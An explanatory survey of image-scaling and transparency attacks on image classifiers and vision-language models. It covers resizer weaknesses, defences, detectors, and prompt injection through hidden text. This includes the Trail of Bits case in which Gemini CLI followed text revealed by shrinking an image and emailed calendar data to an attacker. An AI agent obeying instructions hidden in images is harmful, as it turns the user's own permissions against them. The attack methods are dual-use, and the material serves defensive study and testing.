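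A test image of random black and white pixels avoids this problem. The more pixels a resizer averages, the less the output varies. At a ratio of 10, the standard deviation of the output should be about 13 brightness levels for area averaging and 8.5 for a widened bilinear kernel. It should be about 64 for a fixed bilinear kernel that averages four pixels equally, and about 128 for nearest-neighbour. A developer can run this test automatically after every upgrade.

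### What the libraries did in 2020, and what to set today

Reading the source code is slower than running a test but explains the result. Quiring and colleagues started from an ideal resizer, which would use every pixel at least once and give all the pixels in its window equal weight. The first condition requires a kernel at least as wide as the scaling ratio, σ ≥ β. They then read the code of three libraries and recorded the kernel widths:

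| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not available | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

Any entry without a β becomes unsafe once the ratio is large enough. In OpenCV, this includes Lanczos, a smoother relative of bicubic, though it becomes unsafe at a larger ratio. Pillow widened every kernel except nearest-neighbour, and its windows overlap, so a change that gives one output pixel the value an attacker wants also alters neighbouring output pixels. The attacker has to compensate for all these changes at once.

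Lohn's survey of defaults from the same year mostly matches these findings. TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable by default. Scikit-image, another Python image library, had antialiasing on by default, but programmers could turn it off. Lohn also rated Pillow as harder to attack, but attributed this to shrinking images in several steps. Quiring and colleagues found that Pillow instead uses a single widened kernel. Their explanation is more convincing because they inspected the code, but both explanations lead to the same advice.

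Neither study covers JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, or torchvision's operator for tensors, and the versions in the table are years old. For a current installation, the safest course is to set the behaviour explicitly and then test it, because a later release may change a default. TensorFlow, torchvision and JAX have an `antialias` argument for this. The programmer selects area averaging with `INTER_AREA` in OpenCV and `BOX` in Pillow. Nearest-neighbour resizing is unsafe in every library.

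### When people notice the hidden picture

The danger from a resizer that fails the test depends on the scaling ratio, because the attacker's changes may be visible at some ratios. To find out when people notice them, Quiring and colleagues drew 600 source photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with 120 in each of five ranges of scaling ratio between 2 and 10. They hid a picture of a different class in each photograph. The hidden pictures reached the VGG19 classifier as intended under every scaling method except Pillow's bilinear method, where the attack succeeded 87% of the time because some pairs of pictures had no solution.

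They then showed attack images to 36 people with various occupations. Each person saw three images from each range of ratios and had to say which of three subjects they could see: the source, the hidden target or something unrelated. The attack counted as successful only if the person named the source alone.

For OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attack images went unnoticed at ratios above 5. For Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, participants always spotted the hidden picture, whatever the ratio. The question suggested to participants that an image might contain more than one subject, so a moderator glancing at thousands of uploads would probably miss more than they did. A ratio of 5 is therefore a poor safety limit, since even attentive viewers mostly failed at that point.

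### Averaging all the pixels

Area averaging removes the cause of the attack. To check this, Quiring and colleagues designed two *adaptive attacks*, in which the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it. One slightly changed all the pixels in each block until their average reached the value the attacker wanted. The other turned as few pixels as possible black or white.

Both attacks always produced the hidden picture, but ruined the source. The researchers measured the damage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the similarity of two images in decibels:

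PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared difference)

They regarded a value above 25 dB (a typical difference of about 14 brightness levels per pixel) as a strong match and one below 15 dB (about 45 levels) as a failed attack. Images averaged 8.6 dB (about 95 levels) after the first attack on area averaging and 6.7 dB (about 118 levels) after the second. The second attack changed around half of the pixels in most images and at least 28% in every image.

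The researchers then made the task easier by pairing each target with the source photograph that most resembled it. For the 100 best pairs, similarity rose to 16 dB for the first attack and 12 dB for the second. The 16 dB average is slightly above their threshold for failure, but the hidden picture was visible in every image they inspected. Resemblance therefore helps the attacker, which becomes important when the target is almost identical to the source.

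Pillow's widened kernels don't weight pixels equally, so the researchers attacked these kernels separately. At scaling ratios between 4 and 5, they let the attacker change two pixels in each window freely and the rest by at most 10 levels. The bilinear attack failed on all 120 pairs of pictures. The bicubic attack succeeded once, and that image showed obvious traces of the target.

Lohn measured how much accuracy is lost through averaging by testing 1,000 ImageNet pictures with TensorFlow's antialiasing off and on. For the attack, Lohn resized each picture to 2,000 × 2,000 pixels and hid another picture in it at 299 × 299, the input size of the Inception V3 classifier. The table shows the share of images for which the classifier's top prediction was correct.

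| Classifier and images | Picture that counts as correct | Antialiasing off | Antialiasing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3, normal | visible | 86.9% | 85.0% |
| Inception V3, attacked | visible | 0.2% | 82.1% |
| Inception V3, attacked | hidden | 86.6% | 0.3% |
| VGG16, normal | visible | 71.3% | 69.0% |
| VGG16, attacked | visible | 34.3% | 67.7% |

VGG16 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so the hidden picture never appeared, but stray pixels from it halved the classifier's accuracy. An attack aimed at one model can therefore damage another model that receives the same file. Antialiasing restored nearly all of the lost accuracy on attacked images. It lowered accuracy on normal images by about two percentage points, probably because it blurs the picture slightly.

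Lohn used a simple attack that copies the target's pixels into the positions the resizer reads, and didn't adapt it to antialiasing. The adaptive attacks on Pillow are therefore better evidence that a widened kernel withstands a determined attacker.

The manipulated pixels still contribute to the average, so faint traces of the hidden picture can remain. Quiring and colleagues found that these traces no longer made the classifier give the attacker's answer, but it sometimes gave a different wrong answer. Lohn reports that antialiasing can also be orders of magnitude slower for large images. The added time is small compared with the time a large neural network takes to run, but it may be too long for a camera system that has a fixed time to process each frame.

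### Repairing the pixels before shrinking

Some operators can't change the resizer, for example because a model's accuracy depends on it. Quiring and colleagues designed two filters that clean the image before resizing, so the resizer can stay the same. Both filters rely on the defender knowing, as the attacker does, which pixels the resizer will read.

The *selective median filter* works as follows:

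1. List the pixels that the resizer reads at this ratio.
2. Around each of them, take a window of 2β × 2β pixels.
3. Discard the other listed pixels in the window, since the attacker may have changed them too.
4. Replace the pixel with the median of those that remain.

In the earlier row of 12 pixels, the window around pixel 5 contains several altered pixels, but the filter discards them, leaving only 200s. It restores pixel 5 to 200, and the fixed bilinear kernel then outputs 200, whereas area averaging gave 110.

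The *selective random filter* replaces each pixel with a random one from the same window. It avoids sorting, so its running time doesn't grow with the scaling ratio, while the median filter's grows with the square of the ratio because the windows get larger. But choosing pixels at random makes the small image noisier, and the same file can give slightly different results from one run to the next.

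With either filter applied, none of the attack images that had worked against the unprotected resizers fooled VGG19. The next table shows how often VGG19's output matched its output for the original source image. Each range covers seven combinations of library and method.

| Filter | Attack images | Unmodified images |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 99.6–100% | 98.9–99.6% |
| Random | 88.1–97.7% | 89.1–98.0% |

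The median filter therefore changes the answer for about one normal image in 100, and the random filter changes it for 2 to 11 in 100. Averaged over 2,000 images on a 2.4 GHz server processor, both filters were much slower than nearest-neighbour resizing but nearly ten times faster than one pass through VGG19. The filters would probably take a larger share of the total time if the model ran on a GPU.

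An attacker who knows about the median filter must also alter the surrounding pixels, typically about half of each window. Quiring and colleagues calculated the smallest set of changes that moves a median to a chosen value and used these changes as an adaptive attack. The attack rarely worked unless it could change at least 40% of the pixels in each window, and even changing 20% left clear traces. In a second round of the user study, participants noticed the hidden picture in most cases. In a few others they named only the source image, but the images were so distorted that it was difficult to recognise anything.

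### Detecting attack images

Preventing an attack doesn't reveal that someone attempted it. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring and colleagues give several reasons to detect attacks. An organisation may need to scan a collection of pictures before using or publishing it, or to identify an attacker. It may also be unable to replace the resizer in a closed product it owns.

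Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, raised a further reason. A new resizer can be incompatible with existing systems, and filters alter every image, including harmless ones. Their tool leaves the images unchanged and applies three tests:

- It shrinks and enlarges the image, like the 2019 checks, and compares the result with the original. A hidden picture makes the two very different.
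- It replaces each pixel with the darkest one in its neighbourhood, which tends to bring out the hidden picture, and again compares the result with the original.
- It counts bright points in the image's frequency spectrum. A normal image usually has one at the centre, and an attack adds others.

The tool flags an image if at least two of the tests indicate an attack. Kim and colleagues set the thresholds on one collection of pictures and tested them on another, with 1,000 normal and 1,000 attack images. The tool classified 99.9% correctly when they set the thresholds using examples of the attack, and 99.8% when they used only normal images. With the thresholds from only normal images, it missed 0.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of normal images. The individual tests took from 3 to 174 milliseconds per image on a desktop computer, depending mainly on how each test compared the images.

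Quiring and colleagues retested these methods in 2023 with 585 attack images for each combination of library and resizing method, and got much worse results for some of them. Shrinking and enlarging still reached 98.5% with the simpler of two image comparisons, but only 76.2% with the other. The darkest-pixel test reached 85.2% at best. Counting points in the spectrum reached 50%, no better than guessing.

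They explained the last result by noting that ordinary pictures, such as a photograph of a radiator grille, also have several bright points. That would cause false alarms, but they report none in their table. Since half of the test images were attacks, an accuracy of 50% without false alarms means the test missed every attack. The setting that worked for Kim and colleagues evidently didn't work on other pictures, which is a reason to check any detector on one's own images before trusting its published accuracy.

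The study's own check for peaks at predictable places was more accurate. When the attacker had replaced the whole picture, one version classified every image correctly and another classified 99.9% correctly. When the hidden picture was blended in at 30% strength, both exceeded 99.7%. A different method, which applies the selective median filter and checks how much the image changes, was 99.8% accurate on fully replaced pictures and 93.5% on blended ones.

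For small patterns such as the black square, combining this check with a filter-based method raised accuracy from about 90% to 92%. The combination still missed 14% of altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of normal ones, which would be about 20,000 false alarms in a collection of a million normal images.

To evade the spectrum tests, Quiring and colleagues took images with whole hidden pictures and weakened the telltale peaks to a fifth of their strength. This reduced the detector's accuracy from 99.9% to 63.1%. The hidden picture still fooled the classifier 84% of the time, although the attack image looked less like its source. Adding false peaks worked even better against the other version of the detector, reducing its accuracy to 61.9% while the attack still succeeded in 99% of cases.

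The tests that compare pixels should be harder to evade. If shrinking an image reveals a different picture, enlarging it again can't hide that picture, because enlargement uses every pixel. To get past the median filter, an attacker has to visibly damage the source image. The researchers argued this from the design of the methods and their earlier experiments, without running new attacks. They also noted that an attacker might evade the method for small patterns by spreading a backdoor pattern over several parts of an image. They advise using both kinds of test together and treating detection as an addition to prevention.

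### Attacks on the resizer and the model together

The defences described so far were designed to stop attacks that hide a complete picture. Gao and colleagues object that an attacker may need only the small changes of an adversarial example, and that an unsafe resizer helps hide them.

Gao and colleagues studied an attacker who can submit images and see only the final label. Existing attacks of this kind start with an image that the model gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original. At each step, they add random noise to find out which direction keeps the label wrong. When the image is large, most of this noise falls on pixels that the resizer ignores. Gao and colleagues instead generated the noise at the model's input size and then calculated which changes to the large image would produce it, so that all the noise affects pixels that the resizer uses.

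The experiments used OpenCV's bilinear method to shrink images from 672 × 672 to 224 × 224 pixels. The table compares two existing attacks, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, after 20,000 queries. It gives the share of images misclassified under the same resolution-adjusted limit on how much an attack could change each image.

| Attack | On the model alone | Through the unprotected resizer | Through the median filter |
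|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 53.0% | 90.0% | 67.0% |
| Sign-OPT | 51.6% | 86.3% | 59.4% |

The median filter removed more than half, but not all, of the advantage that the resizer gave the attacker. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to the small size of the changes an adversarial example needs. To hide a picture of a dog in a picture of a cat, an attacker has to change many medians by a large amount, which ruins the source image. An adversarial example needs only slightly different medians, which the attacker can produce with small changes to a few pixels.

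The three tests in Decamouflage failed for a similar reason. The changes were too small to stand out when the image was shrunk and enlarged, and they left no extra points in the spectrum. In all, four of the five defences that Gao and colleagues examined failed. The fifth, the random filter, gave the attacker no advantage. On average, choosing a random pixel from a window has the same effect as averaging the whole window, so no pixel is more useful to the attacker than another.

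The method also worked on Tencent's commercial image-recognition service. With 3,000 queries per image, at a cost of $1.18, HopSkipJump fooled the service on 21.8% of images without exploiting the resizer and on 51.7% with the exploit.

These results don't contradict the claim that the resizing flaw is preventable, because the two studies measured different things. Quiring and colleagues showed that the median filter stops an attacker from hiding a whole picture, which Gao and colleagues don't dispute. Gao and colleagues tested whether the resizer still makes other attacks easier. To prevent that, a defence has to make all pixels count about equally, which is also how Quiring and colleagues described an ideal resizer. Area averaging wasn't among the five defences in the experiments, but Gao and colleagues recommend resizers of this kind over added filters.

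A safe resizer removes the flaw in the resizer but not those in the model. In the table, attacks on the model alone succeeded on about half of the images. An operator who switches to area averaging should expect roughly that level of risk from adversarial examples, and needs separate defences against them. The detection rates from 2023 don't apply to the combined attacks, because Quiring and colleagues left them out of their tests.

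### Choosing a remedy and testing again

For most systems, the best choice is to replace the resizer with one that averages, either by area or with antialiasing. Both withstood the adaptive attacks, and neither has the weakness that Gao and colleagues exploited in the median filter. The main obstacle is a model trained with the old resizer. Gao and colleagues warn that switching can reduce its accuracy and may require retraining, so the operator should compare its accuracy on ordinary images before and after the change. A loss of about two points, as in Lohn's experiment, may be acceptable without retraining.

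The median filter suits a system that has to keep its old resizer, or one where getting the correct answer for an attacked image matters as much as blocking the attack. For example, an attacker gains something if a moderation service merely gives a vague answer. If adversarial examples are also a concern, the random filter is safer, but it causes more errors on normal images.

Limiting the dimensions of uploaded images helps with any resizer but isn't enough to make an unsafe one safe. In a test on photographs of faces, with 10,000 queries, Gao and colleagues' combined attack on the resizer and model succeeded on 90.4% of images at 1,120 × 1,120 pixels and 59.6% at 672 × 672. An attack on the model alone succeeded on 10.8%. A lower limit reduces the attacker's advantage and the time needed for averaging and median filtering. The service should either refuse larger images or shrink them to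 the limit with an averaging method. If it uses the unsafe resizer for this first reduction, an attacker can target the intermediate size.

Automatic rejection makes sense mainly where nobody can change the resizer or filter the images. Elsewhere, the averaging resizer has already made a flagged image harmless, so the flag is more useful as a reason to check the account that sent it, and a false alarm does little harm. For training data, a reviewer can examine flagged pictures at the size the model receives, where a hidden picture is plainly visible.

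After any of these changes, the operator should repeat the column test on the complete production path, using an odd ratio, an even ratio and the largest ratio the service accepts. With an averaging resizer, no column should have a weight of zero throughout. With a filter in front of an unsafe resizer, the test is harder to interpret, because a median filter removes a single bright column by design. The operator should then build a few attack images for the old resizer and confirm that the small images now show the source.

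## Hidden instructions that appear when an assistant shrinks an image

The image-scaling attacks described so far deceive classifiers, which can only return a wrong label. A vision-language model can also read text in an image, so if the hidden picture consists of words, the model may treat them as a request. This is a form of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model processes and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A chatbot without tools can only give a misleading answer in response, but an *agent*, a program in which a model carries out tasks by calling other software, may be able to read a calendar or send an email.

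The victim is also different, because this attack targets the assistant's user. An attacker can upload an image directly to fool a classifier, but to get another person's calendar, they have to get the image to that person, for example through a website or a message, and wait for them to give it to their assistant. The assistant then acts on the hidden text with the user's permissions.

### The calendar leak

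Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which the security firm published in August 2025, describes such an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for the command line. The researchers had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that links applications such as calendars and email. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models access to outside tools. The attack had four steps:

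1. The user gave Gemini CLI an image that looked harmless at full size.
2. The system shrank the image, and text appeared in the smaller version.
3. The model followed the text and called Zapier's tools.
4. The tools sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

Gemini CLI never displayed the smaller image or asked the user to approve the tool calls. It skipped approval because Zapier's default configuration turned on a setting called `trust`. Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI* explains that this setting skips all confirmations for tools from one server and is off by default in Gemini CLI. The leak therefore depended on this setting as well as the hidden instruction, since a confirmation prompt would have given the user a chance to stop it.

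Trail of Bits also reported successful image-scaling attacks on Gemini's web interface and API (programming interface), Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (where developers try out models), and Genspark (another company's assistant). Vertex AI Studio displayed the original image while the model received the smaller one. The researchers described a data leak only for Gemini CLI. The demonstration is good evidence that these products were vulnerable in 2025, but the researchers didn't say how many attempts failed on any product, so the success rate is unknown.

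Newer models rarely require a fixed input size, according to the researchers, but the software around a model may still shrink large images. Before they could attack a product, they had to identify its resizing method. They used test images with checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, which each method distorts differently. They released Anamorpher, an open-source tool that generates attack images for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing. In their bicubic example, shrinking the picture turns its dark areas red and makes black lettering readable against them. Defenders can add their own resizing function to Anamorpher to see what their model would receive.

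*Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), the abstract of a later talk on the work, makes a broader claim of unauthorised tool use across Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark, but gives no test figures. It also lists dithering (imitating missing colours with patterns of dots) and audio conversion as other steps an attacker might exploit.

SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*, a news report on the August demonstration, contains no response from Google or Genspark. Google did comment on a different Gemini CLI flaw in July 2025, which let an attacker run hidden commands. SC Media quotes Google's vulnerability team as saying that Gemini CLI's security model centres on "robust, multi-layered sandboxing", meaning isolation from the rest of the computer. Tracebit, which found that flaw, pointed out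 that Gemini CLI runs without a sandbox by default. A sandbox limits what a program can do on the user's machine, so it may not stop a tool that the user has allowed to send email.

In April 2026, Google changed Gemini CLI to require users to mark a folder as trusted before the program reads configuration files from it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this fixed another flaw, which let an attacker run code on the host by planting a configuration file. The change should also make it harder for permissive settings in a downloaded folder to take effect. It wouldn't help a user who had deliberately installed Zapier's configuration.

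### Using the model's answers to refine an image

The Trail of Bits method requires the attacker to identify the resizer first. Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, tried to avoid this step by using the target model's answers to guide the attack. Their program makes small random changes to a large image, submits the changed image to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and scores the response. The score rises if the attack succeeds, and falls if the image looks less like the original or the model becomes less confident. The program then adjusts the image and tries again, up to 50 times.

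The researchers compared two ways of choosing the next adjustment. Hill climbing keeps a change only if it improves the score, while a genetic algorithm combines several candidate images and adds random variation. Using 20 images and 100 trials per method, they reported 87 successes for hill climbing and 91 for the genetic algorithm. The success rate ranged from 84% to 93% across five questions to the model, one of which asked it to approve or reject something based on the image.

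These rates are less informative than they look, because Zeeshan and Satti counted any unintended classification or response as a success. A model can misclassify an altered picture without having read an instruction in it. They also report no control test using the same altered images without shrinking, so readers cannot tell an image-scaling attack from an ordinary adversarial example, which would cause errors at any size.

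Zeeshan and Satti's attack worked about equally well with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, at 86% to 92%, which makes the second explanation more plausible. Attacks that exploit gaps between kernels usually have to match a particular resizer, and Trail of Bits needed a different approach for each of these methods. Zeeshan and Satti instead concluded that their program exploits something common to all downscaling.

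They call the changes imperceptible but didn't test this on people. They measure visual distance as the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel, divided by 255. It averaged 0.085 for hill climbing and 0.069 for the genetic algorithm, or about 21 and 23 dB on the PSNR scale from the previous section. Both are below the 25 dB that counted there as a strong match between attack image and source. The largest change, 0.22, is about 13 dB, which would have counted there as a failed attack.

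Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't use feedback, and a drop of more than 45% in an agent's decision-making accuracy. The results section gives different success rates and no data for either comparison. Also, at the stated average of 26 seconds per call to the model, the 12.5 calls in an average hill-climbing trial would take more than five minutes, but successful attacks reportedly averaged about two. The study shows that feedback from a model can guide changes to an image, but it is weak evidence about hidden instructions.

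### Text that survives averaging

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues measured more directly whether models read hidden text. They used an image generator to create new scenes rather than altering existing photographs. The scenes are full of fine texture, such as dense foliage or woven fabric, and their overall pattern of light and dark forms words. At full size, the texture breaks up the letters. Shrinking the image blurs away the texture and leaves the letters, much as squinting does.

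This differs from aliasing because the letters are already present as a coarse pattern, so a resizer that averages every pixel preserves them. In a test of defences on 100 images, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without protection and 67% with area averaging. Its success rate stayed between 67% and 69% with a median filter, slight blurring, JPEG compression or random masking.

For the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues combined 30 hidden messages with 10 types of scene to make 300 images of 512 × 512 pixels. They used one model, Qwen2.5-VL, to select images for training the generator, and finalized the 300 test images before showing them to any of the four target models. Each target model described an image at full size and again after the researchers had shrunk it to 64 × 64. Gemini 3 Pro, which did not see the image, then checked both descriptions for the hidden message. The message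 had to appear in the description of the shrunken image but not in the description of the full-size one.

The success rate was 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 60.33% for GPT-4o, 57.67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.33% for Gemini 3 Flash, an average of 58.75%. An existing generator that can embed patterns in natural scenes averaged 41.08%, so an attacker could get much of the effect without the new training method. The researchers then shrank the same images less severely:

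| Size after shrinking | Scaling ratio β | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

At 128 pixels, results ranged from 7.0% for Gemini 3 Flash to 30.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhao and colleagues describe the 64-pixel setting as a stress test and don't claim that assistants shrink images that far. They tested only what models reported, so they also don't claim that people can't see the text at full size.

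The researchers also placed the images on web pages that contained both ordinary and attacker-controlled buttons and other controls, and had two agents navigate the pages. Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67% of runs, compared with 37.33% in the baseline runs, and GPT-4o in 30.33%, compared with 12.67%. Both agents acted on the instruction far less often than they noticed it. Gemini 3 Flash took an action that served the attacker in 4.00% of runs, up from 2.33% in the baseline, and GPT-4o in 3.67%, up from 1.67%. If each rate comes from the 300 test cases, these increases are only five and six runs, and chance could account for much of them.

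### Why the success rates can't be compared

A reader who puts 91%, 58.75% and 4% side by side might conclude that one attack is far stronger than another, but the researchers were counting different events:

| Test | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, Gemini CLI | calendar data reached the attacker | shown once, no rate |
| Zeeshan and Satti | the model gave an unintended classification or response | 87% and 91% |
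| Zhao and colleagues, descriptions | the model reported the message only after shrinking | 58.75% |
| Zhao and colleagues, web agents | the agent took an action that served the attacker | 4.00% and 3.67% |

The studies also used different set-ups. Trail of Bits attacked finished products and relied on each product's own resizing. Zhao and colleagues shrank the images for their description test themselves, so the test shows how models read small images but not whether a particular product produces such images. Zeeshan and Satti used one model and let the attack adapt to that model's answers, whereas Zhao and colleagues fixed their images in advance.

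Even within one study, the success rate depends heavily on how answers are judged. When Zhao and colleagues tested their detector, they first used a model that gave credit for partly recovered messages, and the rate without any defence was 61.4%. When they required an exact match, the rate for the same test fell to 15.7%.

### Calculating the ratio for a large upload

The scaling ratio in a real assistant depends on the size of the upload and the size to which the service reduces it. Zeeshan and Satti used images of up to 4,368 × 4,368 pixels. If a service shrank an image of that maximum size to 1,024 × 1,024, β would be 4,368/1,024, or about 4.3. By the limit given earlier, r ≤ σ²/β², a fixed bilinear kernel would then use at most 22% of the original pixels and a fixed bicubic kernel at most 88%. If the service shrank the image to 512 × 512, β would be about 8.5, and the limits would fall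 to 5.5% and 22%. A service that keeps images larger therefore gives an attacker fewer unused pixels for preserving the harmless picture.

The results for textured scenes are harder to apply to larger images. Shrinking a 4,096-pixel image to 512 pixels gives the same ratio (β = 8) as shrinking a 512-pixel image to 64, but the output has 64 times as many pixels and so has room for much more text. All the test images started at 512 pixels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attack weakened at larger output sizes because the ratio was lower or because the output had more detail. An operator therefore can't assume that a large upload is safe just because the service never produces a tiny image.

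### Comparing an image at several sizes

Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard, a detector that checks whether an image contains the same text at different sizes. A model first transcribes the image at 512 pixels. ScaleGuard then shrinks the image to 256, 128 and 64 pixels with each of three resizing methods, and the model transcribes all nine versions. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text that was absent at full size appears consistently in the small versions.

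The researchers set ScaleGuard's detection thresholds on 30 attack images and 30 normal ones, then tested it on 70 of each. It rejected 28 attack images and no normal ones, which reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. They then gave the attacker access to ScaleGuard and retrained the image generator once on examples that had evaded it. On 40 new attack images, ScaleGuard still reduced the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%, but it rejected 27.5% of the images, compared with 40% before the attacker adapted. A more persistent attacker might evade it more often.

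In the first test, ScaleGuard let through 17 of the 43 attack images that would have worked without it, so it can't protect a sensitive system on its own. It raised no false alarms on 70 normal images, but the true rate could still be around 4%, which would be troublesome for a service that receives millions of pictures. Images of signs and documents may cause more false alarms than others if shrinking makes the model misread their text. The detector also needs ten transcriptions for each image, and the researchers didn't measure the delay.

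### Resizer, application or model

The apparent cause of the calendar leak depends on which part of the system one examines, and each explanation leads to a different repair.

If the resizer is at fault, the remedy is an averaging resizer, which prevents aliasing. Trail of Bits nevertheless advise against looking for the least vulnerable algorithm, because attacks aren't limited to the three methods their tool supports. They would prefer services to limit upload dimensions and not shrink images at all. Their advice understates the value of averaging, but the textured scenes support their wider point, since no ordinary resizing method stopped them. If services refused large images, people uploading photographs from a phone would have to shrink the pictures themselves, although they could then see the result before submitting it.

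Others blame the application for hiding what the model receives. One of Anamorpher's developers, describing a live demonstration for AI Tinkerers, faults systems that shrink images "behind the scenes without showing the result to the user". Trail of Bits recommend a preview of the processed image, even for command-line tools and APIs. The preview has to come from the last resizing step. If a company's server shrinks the image again after the user's program has displayed it, the user still sees the wrong version. An automatic comparison such as ScaleGuard is more suitable for an agent that browses hundreds of web pages alone, since nobody is there to look at a preview.

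A third explanation is that the model shouldn't follow instructions written in a picture, resized or not. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) supports this with experiments that involved no shrinking. The researchers added text such as "Do not describe the image" to pictures of a tiger and asked several models what the pictures showed. The attack's success was closely related to the model's number of parameters. The researchers attributed this to larger models being better at following instructions, so a more capable model may be more vulnerable.

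Google has sometimes placed responsibility with the user. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes an attack that hides instructions for Gemini in invisible email text. Google called it social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people, and declined to treat it as a security bug. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a resized image, because even a careful user who inspects the original file may not see what the model will read.

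Teaching models to ignore such text would address this third cause, but until that works reliably, it is safer to assume that some hidden instructions will get through. Trail of Bits therefore considers the strongest defence to be limiting what those instructions can do. Text in an image shouldn't be able to start a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. This restriction would have interrupted the calendar leak whichever resizer the system used, and it also covers instructions hidden in emails or web pages.

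Other filters block only some of the routes through which data can leak. Google says Gemini refuses to display images from external addresses and checks for suspicious links, which makes it harder to leak data through a web address. But the calendar data leaked through an email tool that the configuration already allowed.

One weakness of confirmation is that people can switch it off for convenience. When Gemini CLI asks about a tool call, the user can allow it once, always allow that tool, always allow every tool from that server, or cancel. Someone who approves many calls a day will be tempted to allow the whole server, which has much the same effect as the `trust` setting in the demonstration.

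Removing unnecessary tools altogether is safer. Google documents two settings for this in Gemini CLI, `includeTools` and `excludeTools`, which control which of a server's tools the model can use. An assistant that reads a calendar but never sends messages can run without the email tool, so a hidden instruction can't make it email the data out. The Black Hat Europe abstract recommends a stricter design called the action selector pattern, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions. This works for narrow tasks such as looking up an order, but it would make a general assistant that combines many tools much less useful.

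## Other steps that make the model's image differ from the displayed one

Resizing is one of several steps that can make the model's image differ from the displayed one. Many image files contain display instructions, such as each pixel's transparency and the picture's orientation. Browsers and photo viewers apply these instructions, but preprocessing code often ignores them. An averaging resizer doesn't prevent this, because the images already differ before resizing.

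### Transparency

Formats such as PNG can store a fourth number for each pixel besides red, green and blue. This *alpha* value, α, sets the pixel's opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). A viewer blends the pixel with its own background:

displayed value = α × stored value + (1 − α) × background

Suppose a pixel has a stored grey value of 0 (black) and an opacity of 10%. On a white web page it appears as 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 255 = 229.5, a light grey. Most models accept only three channels, and the easiest way to get three is to delete the fourth, which holds the opacity. The model then receives the stored 0, so its input is black where the user sees light grey.

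Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, used this to hide one picture behind another. The attacker stores the model's picture in the colour channels and calculates the alpha values that make it look like a different picture on a white background. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula for each pixel is

α = (1 − picture for people) / (1 − picture for the model)

Since α can't exceed 1, the model's picture has to be at least as dark as the visible one at every pixel. Where the model's picture is lighter, it shows through. The calculation took about 13 milliseconds for a 256 × 256-pixel image on a basic laptop.

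The same file looks different in viewers with other backgrounds. The black pixel at 10% opacity appears as follows:

| Viewer | Background | Displayed value |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsers, iPhone Photos | 255 | 230 |
| Mac Preview | 150 | 135 |
| Windows 10 Photos | 64 | 58 |
| Any viewer with a black background | 0 | 0 |

Xia and Chen limited the hidden picture to the darkest fifth of the brightness range and the visible one to the rest. The paper's pseudocode swaps these ranges by mistake. A nearly black hidden picture adds almost nothing to the blend, so grey backgrounds only darken the visible picture. On a black background only the hidden picture remains, and the equations have no solution that works on both white and black backgrounds. All 20 participants in a study named the visible picture and noticed nothing odd.

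To find out how common the flaw was, the researchers read the image-loading code of 80 open-source models and tested 20 cloud services. OpenCV's usual reading function returns only the three colour channels by default. Pillow and TensorFlow can also return the transparency channel, but programmers generally kept only the first three. Of the 100 systems, 98 discarded transparency, and every attack image worked on them. ChatGPT-4 read a speed limit of 75 from a sign that people saw as 20, and Amazon's Rekognition identified a photograph of Joe Biden as Barack Obama with 99.9% confidence.

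A success rate of 100% mainly reflects how uniformly the code around the models handled transparency, since the models received a clear picture and described it correctly. PNG files worked on every system, while some systems rejected TIFF, WebP, SVG or GIF files with an error.

The attack is limited to grey pictures and grey areas of colour pictures. Each pixel has one alpha value for all three colour channels, so the attacker can't choose the displayed red, green and blue separately. X-rays and many road signs are still suitable targets.

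*Transparency Attacks* (2024) had described this idea a year earlier, with GPT-4 Vision among the affected systems. In a follow-up, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), GPT-4 Vision described a hidden chart of falling share prices while people saw one of rising prices.

#### Blending onto the right background

Preprocessing code can blend the image onto a background instead of discarding alpha, but this prevents a mismatch only if the viewer uses the same background. A grey value of 128 at 20% opacity becomes 26 on black and 230 on white. Google's Bard blended images onto black, so Xia and Chen could still attack it with files made for a black background. Google's Cloud Vision API blended onto white, as an ordinary browser does, so according to Xia and Chen's equations no file can deceive both that service and a person using such a browser.

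The simplest fix is to blend every uploaded image onto the same background when it arrives, save the result without an alpha channel, and use that copy for both display and the model.

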